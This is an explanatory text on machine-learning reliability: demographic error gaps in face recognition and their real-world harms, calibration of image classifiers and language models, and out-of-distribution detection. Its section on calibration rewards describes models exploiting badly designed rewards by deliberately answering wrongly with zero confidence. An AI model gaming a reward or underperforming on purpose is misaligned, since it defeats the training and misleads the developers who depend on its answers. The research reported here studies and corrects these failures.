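*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the largest study of whether matching errors differ between groups, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US government records, including police mugshots, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels, so for the other photographs the team used country of birth instead and chose countries with little long-distance immigration.

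False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. In American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had more false matches than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

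False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and which groups had higher rates depended on the type of photograph. In mugshots, which police take with standardized equipment, Black and white people had the lowest rates. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have higher rates.

Several algorithms from China were exceptions, with low false match rates for East Asian faces. Some gallery-search algorithms also had no detectable differences in false alarms between groups, and NIST noted in its summary that the most equitable of these were among the most accurate. A buyer therefore has to know how the particular algorithm performs.

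Like Amazon, Grother and colleagues also complained that many people had cited studies of gender classification as evidence about face recognition. But their own results showed large differences between demographic groups in recognition too.

### The latest figures

NIST continues to test new algorithms. The one-to-one results in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, compare high-quality portraits of different people who have the same sex, age group and region of birth. The Federation of American Scientists calculated averages for the ten best algorithms:

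| Groups compared | Ratio of false match rates |
| --- | --- |
| People from West Africa and people from Eastern Europe | about 23 |
| Women and men | about 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20 to 35 | about 2.9 |

These differences add up for people who belong to several of the affected groups. The most accurate algorithm had a false match rate of about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65, which is 358 times as high.

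That extreme ratio may be unreliable, because there are fewer photographs of such narrow groups and dividing one uncertain number by another increases the uncertainty. Wrong names in the records can also look like false matches, and may be more common for some countries. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the difference between racial groups in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. He has a commercial interest in a low figure, but he may also have seen data that outsiders have not.

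NIST sets the threshold for gallery searches so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery produce a false alarm. In the examples it highlights, the rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women, or roughly 40% of searches, and about 19 times as high for West African women. With another algorithm, the rate stayed within three times the rate for Eastern European women.

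These ratios partly reflect the make-up of the gallery. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances for a false match. Dividing each false alarm rate by the size of the group gives a rough rate per comparison. This lowers the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50.

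Overall error rates have roughly halved every two years for several decades. By March 2026 the best algorithm missed one match in 500 when comparing mugshots, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. As errors become rarer, the absolute difference between groups shrinks even if the ratio stays the same. The ratio may soon hardly matter for unlocking a phone, but it matters more where photographs are poor. The same algorithm missed about one match in 30 when it compared pictures from a self-service kiosk with visa photographs, and pictures from security cameras are usually much worse than those from kiosks.

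The ratios have not fallen steadily. The Federation of American Scientists examined eight companies that had submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and ROC had reduced the differences between regions, sexes and age groups. SenseTime's differences had grown, and the other four companies had mixed results. Improving accuracy does not automatically reduce these differences.

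### Causes of the differences

A network that has seen few faces from a group may not learn the details that distinguish its members, and so may give different people in that group similar scores. The results for Chinese algorithms fit this explanation, as does a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian ones. Grother, who led NIST's study, called the results from Asia an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help, though the study did not investigate causes.

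Some experiments that trained on equal numbers of photographs from each group still produced unequal results, and in a few cases less balanced data produced more equal ones. Photographs in a balanced set can still differ in other ways. BUPT-Balancedface, a training set with equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, shows the Asian and Indian faces at a larger size than the others. Group differences in hair, beards and make-up could also affect the results, and researchers have not been able to separate these influences.

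Poor exposure and image quality mainly cause false non-matches. An underexposed photograph of a dark-skinned person loses detail, and a camera at the wrong height photographs tall people from below. Both make two pictures of one person look less alike. But NIST finds large variations in false matches even with excellent photographs.

The threshold turns small differences in scores into large differences in false matches. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 in group A and 1 in group B, and the threshold is 4. The false match rates are

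group A: P(score ≥ 4) ≈ 0.00003

group B: P(score ≥ 4) ≈ 0.00135

A shift of one standard deviation has made false matches 43 times as common. Most systems use one fixed threshold for everybody because the software can't reliably determine which group the person in the picture belongs to. Raising the threshold to 5 would lower group B's false match rate to 0.00003, but it would also cause more false non-matches in both groups. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches, which resembles training a network for the group on which it performs worst. To do this, the operator must first test the system on every group.

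### False alarms at Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, did no such testing. From 2012 to 2020, it used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. The system raised thousands of false alarms. Employees followed customers, ordered them out, called the police or searched them, in one case an 11-year-old girl. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

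Almost everyone who walks into a shop is innocent, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more wrong alerts than right ones. Customers from a group with a higher false alarm rate are then wrongly confronted more often. If a store scans 1,000 innocent customers from each of two groups, with false alarm rates of 0.2% and 3.8% (NIST's ratio of 19), it will wrongly flag 2 people from the first group and 38 from the second.

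The FTC found more false alarms in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities, and the company's decisions made the problem much worse. It had placed the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, filled the gallery with poor photographs and failed to warn employees that alerts could be wrong. It never measured the system's accuracy, before or after introducing it. A better algorithm would have reduced false alarms, but employees would still have treated each remaining one as proof.

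### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026, police in the United States had arrested the wrong person after a face recognition error in at least nine documented cases. Most of those arrested were Black. Nobody knows how many other cases there are. For comparison, New York's police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it.

The cases that the Federation of American Scientists describes involve serious mistakes by the police as well as the software:

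- Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault on a security guard. The software had picked him from a grainy picture of a partly hidden face under a hood, and police later admitted that they had steered the guard towards identifying him.
- Robert Williams was arrested for theft after someone who worked for the store's insurer picked him from a set of photographs. That person had seen only the surveillance video. The police did not check where Williams had been at the time.
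- Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking. The woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

Police searches often work differently from Rite Aid's. Grother and colleagues explain that investigators commonly set the threshold to zero, so the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 most similar faces. If the culprit is not in the gallery, all 50 are innocent, even if the algorithm is perfectly equitable. The harm comes when an officer treats a place on the list as evidence of guilt.

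Showing the candidate to a witness is a weak check, because the software has searched a huge gallery for the person who looks most like the one in the picture. A witness is therefore quite likely to pick that person out of a line-up even if he is innocent, and the identification adds little to the software's finding that the two look alike. A check by an officer is also limited, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult pictures as the software and are worse at recognizing faces of other races than their own.

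Police practice therefore explains these arrests better than differences in false match rates do. In each of the three cases above, ordinary detective work could have cleared the suspect. The software still contributed by supplying the name of someone the police might otherwise never have considered.

Nine cases are too few to show why most of the victims were Black. Unequal accuracy is one possible reason. Black people may also be overrepresented in mugshot galleries, which would give them more chances of being falsely matched. Police may also run more searches on them, as an earlier investigation cited by Buolamwini and Gebru found. A more equitable algorithm would help only with unequal accuracy. Such errors also affect white people. Police in North Dakota accused a white grandmother from Tennessee of bank fraud, and she spent nearly six months in jail, although she had never been to North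 Dakota.

Some places now restrict police use of face recognition. Detroit requires other evidence before officers put a suspect found by face recognition in a line-up, which addresses the problem with witnesses. Maryland limits searches to certain serious crimes and requires prosecutors to tell the defence about any search, while Montana and Utah require a warrant. San Francisco and Boston have banned police from using the technology.

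New York's police must treat a face recognition match only as a lead, and a special unit reviews the pictures before and after each search. Officers still arrested Trevis Williams after the software suggested him and the victim picked him from a set of photographs. Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.

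## How confidence drifted away from accuracy

IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women looked much lower when the company counted only predictions made with more than 99% confidence. Customers can use confidence in a similar way, acting on the confident predictions and having a person check the rest. A hospital might send scans with low-confidence predictions to a doctor, and a car might rely on its other sensors when it has low confidence about whether a pedestrian is ahead. But a 99% cutoff is misleading unless the network is right about 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence. By 2017, the confidence of the most accurate image classifiers was often much higher than their accuracy.

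### Measuring calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

If a classifier is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right. A classifier can be calibrated and still be bad at its task. On a test with ten equally common classes, one of which is "cat", a program that labels every picture "cat" with 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it can't tell the classes apart.

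No finite test can check the definition at every value of p, because few predictions have exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort predictions into ranges of confidence, called bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident one lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

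ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Take 100 predictions in three bins:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.060 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.11, or 11%. This classifier is overconfident in every bin, so its ECE equals the gap between its average confidence (85%) and its overall accuracy (74%).

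### A small network and a 110-layer one

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer CNN from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The ResNet misclassified 27.8% of images and LeNet 44.9%, but the ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) was higher, at 16.5% compared with 4.9%. The ResNet's accuracy was about 72%, so if it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 89%. This surprised the researchers, because a 2005 study had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks.

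The pair is the most extreme example in the paper. On CIFAR-10, the same two designs had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 3.0% and 4.6%, and two networks tested on ImageNet had ECEs of 5.5% and 6.3%. Most of the networks, including some that classified documents, had ECEs between 4% and 10%.

To find out what had changed since LeNet, the team varied the design and training of networks on CIFAR-100:

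- Depth and width: adding layers, or filters within each layer, lowered the classification error but raised the ECE substantially.
- Batch normalization: this technique rescales the signals inside a network and makes deep networks easier to train. It made a six-layer CNN slightly more accurate and worse calibrated.
- Weight decay: this is a penalty on large weights, which developers had come to use less. Calibration kept improving as the team strengthened the penalty, well past the point of best accuracy.

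Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. For example, a deeper network also fits its training images more closely, and that closer fit may be what causes the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

### How training rewards extra confidence

One proposed explanation for overconfidence is that training can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by making a large network more confident, even after it classifies almost every training image correctly. Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 4, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Its confidence is 0.94 and the loss is 0.066. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.997 and cuts the loss to 0.003 without changing the prediction.

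If the second class is the correct one for a new image, doubling the logits raises the loss from 3.1 to 6.0. Such increases are rare during training because the network misclassifies so few training images.

A training curve for a 110-layer ResNet fits this account. Late in training, the loss on test images rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so developers who judged networks by their error rate had good reason to keep training. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) suggests that the explanation may be more complicated, because theoretical work on simpler models has found that calibration does not worsen steadily as parameters are added.

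### Temperature scaling

The remedy that worked best was also the simplest. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

With the logits 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are

| Temperature | First class | Second class | Third class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| T = 2 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

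A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the classes but keeps their order the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change.

Developers keep the trained weights fixed and choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on the validation set, which takes a fraction of a second. The same loss that can cause overconfidence during training can correct it here, because the network makes mistakes on validation images and a single number cannot be tuned to fit each image separately.

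| Network | Test data | ECE before | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs of 200 bird species | 9.2% | 1.9% |

Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, did worse. It gives every pair of classes its own weight, so CIFAR-100 requires 10,000 weights, with only 5,000 validation images to fit them on. It raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Matrix scaling can also change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear method of this kind that never does.

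The main limit is that T is fitted on validation images from the training distribution. A temperature that suits one hospital's X-rays may be wrong for another's, and confidence is harder to calibrate on shifted or unfamiliar data. The validation set also has to be large enough that the network gets some images wrong. If it gets every image right, the best temperature is zero, which makes every prediction completely certain.

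A single temperature also corrects calibration only on average. Suppose a classifier is 80% confident about everyone but is right for 95% of people in group A and 65% in group B. If the groups are equally large, the classifier is perfectly calibrated overall, with an ECE of zero, yet it is overconfident by 15 percentage points about group B.

### Newer image classifiers

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 models from 16 families and found that calibration did not generally worsen as networks grew, although the 2017 results had seemed to imply that it would. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, especially Vision Transformers, which rely on attention, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither attention nor convolution. CLIP was also well calibrated for its accuracy.

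Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet pictures, consistent with the earlier study. But size did not explain the differences between families, because at any given accuracy the Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of large ResNets. The amount of training data did not explain them either. The team compared BiT models that had first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and for one small version the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively.

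Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is the main cause. They reached this view partly by ruling out other explanations, because the model families also differ in their training recipes. Convolution itself does not make a network overconfident, since BiT is built from ResNets and was well calibrated before any correction.

They also asked which model a user should choose when one is more accurate and another is better calibrated. In their example, a classifier may pass uncertain cases to a person for a fixed penalty, and a wrong answer carries a larger one. Of two BiT models, one had an error rate 8 points lower and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty as long as it passed on no more than about 70% of cases. A large gap in calibration could reverse this, but the gaps among the newer models were mostly small.

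### What binning does to the score

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned, and wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.91, and the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.79. Both averages are 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every prediction in it is off by 10 points.

Narrow bins can make a classifier look less calibrated than it is, because each bin holds few predictions and its accuracy varies by chance. Even if a classifier is perfectly calibrated at 80% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy will average about 3 percentage points in a bin of 100 predictions and about 10 in a bin of ten. Expected calibration error (ECE) counts these gaps as miscalibration.

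The chance error is smaller for more accurate models, which can distort comparisons. When Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for the BiT models after temperature scaling, the points lay close to a straight line, but whether it rose or fell depended on the number of bins. A reader could therefore conclude from the same data either that accuracy helps calibration or that accuracy harms it.

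This does not undermine the main finding from 2017. With 15 bins and 10,000 test images, chance adds at most about 1.5 points to the ECE of a calibrated network, far less than the ResNet's 16.5%. But after temperature scaling, many networks score between 1% and 2%, and differences that small mean little. The Brier score is an alternative that needs no bins. It is the average of (c − correct)², where c is the confidence and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it measures something slightly different. Minderer and colleagues found similar relationships between model families with both measures.

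### Token probability and stated confidence

A language model is also a classifier. At each step, it uses a softmax to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to the token "B" is its confidence in answer B. A user can also ask the model for its confidence, but the stated figure, such as "90%", is generated text and need not match the token probability.

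Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, using the cross-entropy loss. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, usually with example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred or correct responses. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that token probabilities matched accuracy well in the base model and less well after post-training, and it became a standard reference for this effect. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites the report for the explanation that reinforcement learning from human feedback "collapses" the range of answers a model gives.

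A new generation of models could still be better calibrated than the last. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested models on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. Among answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right. Only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made the most direct comparison of base and post-trained models, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six openly available models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table gives the ECE for both kinds of confidence, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

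| Model | Token probability: base | Token probability: post-trained | Stated percentage: base | Stated percentage: post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 (30) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

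Post-training worsened calibration in every case but raised accuracy by about four points on average. The chat format, which marks text as coming from the user or the assistant, explained only a small part of the decline in calibration.

The figures for stated confidence need care because the researchers asked each model about all four options separately, and three of the four were always wrong. A model that answered "80%" every time would have an ECE of 0.55. The right half of the table therefore partly measures how readily a model agrees with whatever answer it is given. This may be why the results seem to conflict with a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

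The models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The difference averaged between 16 and 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the model's answer as the user's was a simple fix that reduced the ECE, though it made almost no difference for the largest Llama model when that model stated its confidence.

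Newer models can also be badly overconfident, at least on trick questions. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short handwritten answers to their writers' ages and genders. She chose texts that defied stereotypes, such as a formal answer from a teenager. Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 and the older GPT-4o did no better than guessing, but their stated confidence averaged 73% to 88%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 67%. Three texts are too few to show how common such errors are.

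### Why base models are calibrated

The same cross-entropy loss that made image classifiers overconfident seems to keep base language models calibrated. One likely reason is that an image classifier sees the same training pictures many times, while a base model usually sees most of its training text only once or a few times, so it has much less opportunity to memorize the right answers and reduce its loss by becoming more confident.

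Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a more formal explanation, which also covers longer answers, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have the same meaning but different tokens, the researchers sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

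If a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss by giving slightly less probability to its most likely answer on all of them. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should find such an easy improvement if the model can predict its likely answer before it starts generating text. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. The claim that training finds these improvements rests on weaker theorems and on experiments.

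The theory predicts that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly, and the experimental results matched this prediction on four sets of questions, with models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The theory does not predict good calibration for models that reason step by step, because they can't predict their answer in advance, or for post-trained models, because they are trained for a different objective, and both kinds of model were often poorly calibrated.

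Because a language model samples its answers, it may solve a problem in three attempts out of ten, whereas a standard image classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the probability that a particular response is right from the probability that the model will solve the problem on a given attempt, here 30%. Someone deciding whether to let the model try again needs the second probability.

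### Overconfidence from reinforcement learning

Rewarding only correct answers can destroy a model's calibration. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these are also the chances that each is right. If it samples answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, though A is still right only 60% of the time.

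*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Qwen3-8B during training on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. The model's average confidence on a mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Although its reasoning improved, the part of the ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Human feedback can have a similar effect through a different mechanism. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that the programs used to score responses often give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are right.

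### Rewarding calibrated answers

Developers can instead ask the model to state a confidence c with each answer and include it in the reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analyse several such rewards, including one proposed by Damani and colleagues:

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

If the model has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence, its expected reward is 0.36. If it states 100%, the expected reward falls to 0.20. The expected reward is higher when the model states its confidence accurately, and also when its answer is more likely to be right.

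The first term is essential because, without it, a model with a 60% chance of being right would expect a reward of −0.24 for an honest attempt, but could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Giving the penalty too much weight creates the same incentive on hard questions. If the penalty counts double, a model with a 40% chance of being right expects −0.08 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberate mistake. Tan and colleagues found that models learn to exploit badly designed rewards on some questions in practical datasets.

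Even a sound reward may reduce accuracy somewhat. Ma and colleagues argue that in an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence, so the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict. Their method lets the model finish its reasoning before it gives a confidence, then rewards the two parts separately. Across five mathematics tests, accuracy improved by 11.8%, about as much as with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the ECE fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128. Some of that drop comes from the better answers. If accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points, that alone could account for about 0.12 of it.

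*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a correct response for agreeing with the model's other responses to the same question and a wrong response for disagreeing with them. This makes agreement between responses a better guide to accuracy, without using stated confidence.

Training for calibration can also teach a model when not to answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first told a small model how confident it had to be before answering, with larger penalties for mistakes at higher thresholds. The model largely ignored the threshold. They got much better results by training it to state its confidence and then discarding answers below the threshold. On hard math problems, this improved the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.81 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5.

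On factual questions outside its training, the small model's calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it answered far fewer correctly. A model that is usually wrong can be well calibrated just by stating low confidence almost every time, so the mathematics result is better evidence that the model had learned to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

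## Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Calibration compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy on pictures that belong to one of its categories. If a picture belongs to none of them, every possible answer is wrong, so high confidence is misplaced even if the network is well calibrated on ordinary test images. The network still makes a prediction, even for a nonsensical input, as Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to identify inputs outside the classifier's categories before anyone acts on the predictions.

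### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune made pictures that look like static or abstract patterns to people, but that networks classified as particular objects with nearly 100% confidence. A program started with random pictures and altered them slightly over many rounds, keeping the picture that had received the network's highest confidence so far for each category.

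The program drew pictures either by changing pixels separately, which produced static, or by using mathematical functions that tend to produce stripes, symmetry and repetition.

| Network | Kind of picture | Rounds | Median confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit classifier (MNIST) | Separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.6% |
| AlexNet | Regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.1% |

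The regular patterns often contained some feature of the predicted object. The "school bus" image, for example, consisted of yellow and black stripes. Removing some of the repeated elements usually lowered the network's confidence, so the network was adding up local evidence without needing the whole object. This fits the later finding that CNNs rely heavily on texture.

One remedy is to add a category for fooling images and retrain the network. This lowered AlexNet's median confidence in newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%, but it did not help the digit classifier. Even after 15 rounds of retraining, the program still produced new fooling images that the classifier labeled with 99.99% confidence.

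A program searched for these pictures, so people are unlikely to come across them by accident. They matter because they show that a network can label a picture with almost complete confidence even when it looks nothing like the pictures the network was trained on.

### Why softmax cannot answer "none of these"

Because softmax probabilities add up to 1, a classifier with ten categories always gives at least one of them a probability of 10% or more. That alone would be harmless, because the network could give all ten about the same probability when an input is unfamiliar. But ordinary training never rewards it for doing so, because every training picture belongs to a category and the loss only measures how well the network tells the categories apart.

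The softmax also throws away information that might help. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

exp(z_k + c) / Σ exp(z_j + c) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

A network's output probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the first category a probability of 94%, and so do logits of −6, −9 and −10, although the second set indicates much less evidence for all three categories. A later method, the energy score, therefore uses log Σ exp(z_k), where z_k are the logits. This is about 4.1 for the first set and −5.9 for the second.

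Low confidence is also ambiguous. Suppose a digit classifier assigns 50% probability each to "1" and "7". The digit may be so smudged that nobody could tell which it is. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and more training pictures would not remove it. Or the writer may have used a style of 7 that was missing from the training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the network has learned, and more training pictures would reduce it. A clinic would want to take a better photograph in the first case and ask a specialist in the second.

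### The maximum-softmax baseline and ODIN

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the simplest detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). It uses the confidence itself as the score:

S(x) = max over k of p_k(x)

The detector accepts a picture as familiar if S(x) reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that the confidence could be misleading. In their example, a digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But the detector only needs familiar pictures to typically score higher than unfamiliar ones. If familiar pictures typically get 99%, a threshold between 91% and 99% still separates them from the noise fairly well. Their paper also established the AUC, with familiar pictures as the positive cases, as a standard way to compare detectors.

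This detector cannot catch fooling images, because the search that produces them maximizes exactly the number it checks.

ODIN, which Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), makes two changes to the baseline. It divides the logits by a temperature T, as temperature scaling does, but with T at around 1,000 instead of a value that calibrates the network. For K categories and a very large T, the highest probability is approximately

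(1/K) × [1 + (z_max − z_mean) / T]

The score then depends on how far the top logit stands above the average of all the logits. For example, a picture with logits 10, 8 and −6 and another with logits 3, 0.3 and 0.3 both have an ordinary confidence of 88%. The top logit is 6 above the average for the first but only 1.8 above it for the second, so ODIN rates the first as more familiar.

ODIN also nudges every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence:

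x' = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_max(x; T))

This nudge does the reverse of Goodfellow's one-step attack, since it strengthens the current prediction. Liang and colleagues found that it tends to raise the scores of familiar pictures more than those of unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them.

Detectors are usually compared at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures. On one CIFAR-10 network, the baseline also accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar pictures, while ODIN accepted only 4.3%. But the researchers had used some unfamiliar pictures to choose ODIN's settings, and a developer does not know in advance what will turn up. The gain is smaller in harder tests. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for ImageNet classes and four unfamiliar datasets, where the baseline accepts 69.6% of unfamiliar pictures on average and ODIN 47.8%.

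### Dropout and deep ensembles

Another approach is to train several networks and check whether they agree on an input. They should agree when the training data are enough to determine the answer. Otherwise, each network's answer depends on chance differences in its training, and the answers may differ.

Training many networks is expensive, and Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani found a cheap substitute in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016). Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, which makes it harder for the network to memorize its training set. Developers normally keep all the units on once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani left dropout running, put the same picture through the network N times and averaged the results:

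p(y | x) ≈ (1/N) × [p(y | x, w_1) + … + p(y | x, w_N)]

Here w_n is the set of weights that remain in pass n. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this method approximates Bayesian inference, in which a prediction averages over all the weights that are plausible given the data. In one demonstration, they rotated a handwritten digit 1 in steps and ran it through a network 100 times at each angle. At some angles, the outputs for different digits spread out so widely that they overlapped, although a single pass could still give a confident prediction.

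The approximation is rough. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows, but the spread of predictions between passes need not shrink if the dropout rate is fixed.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell trained several networks of the same design, typically five, and averaged their probabilities to form a deep ensemble. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training pictures. When the researchers showed letters to networks trained on digits, the ensemble's uncertainty rose as they added networks, while dropout still produced confident answers for some of the letters. An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation as a single network, in both training and use.

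An ensemble also gives a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

which is 0 bits when one category has all the probability and 1 bit when two categories have 50% each. For M members with predictions p_1 to p_M and average prediction p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/M) × [H(p_1) + … + H(p_M)] + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies estimates the aleatoric part, because it is the doubt that remains within each network. The disagreement is whatever is left over. It is never negative, and it estimates the epistemic part. Suppose two members have to decide whether a digit is a 1 or a 7:

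| Member A (1 / 7) | Member B (1 / 7) | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99% / 1% | 1% / 99% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 99% / 1% | 99% / 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

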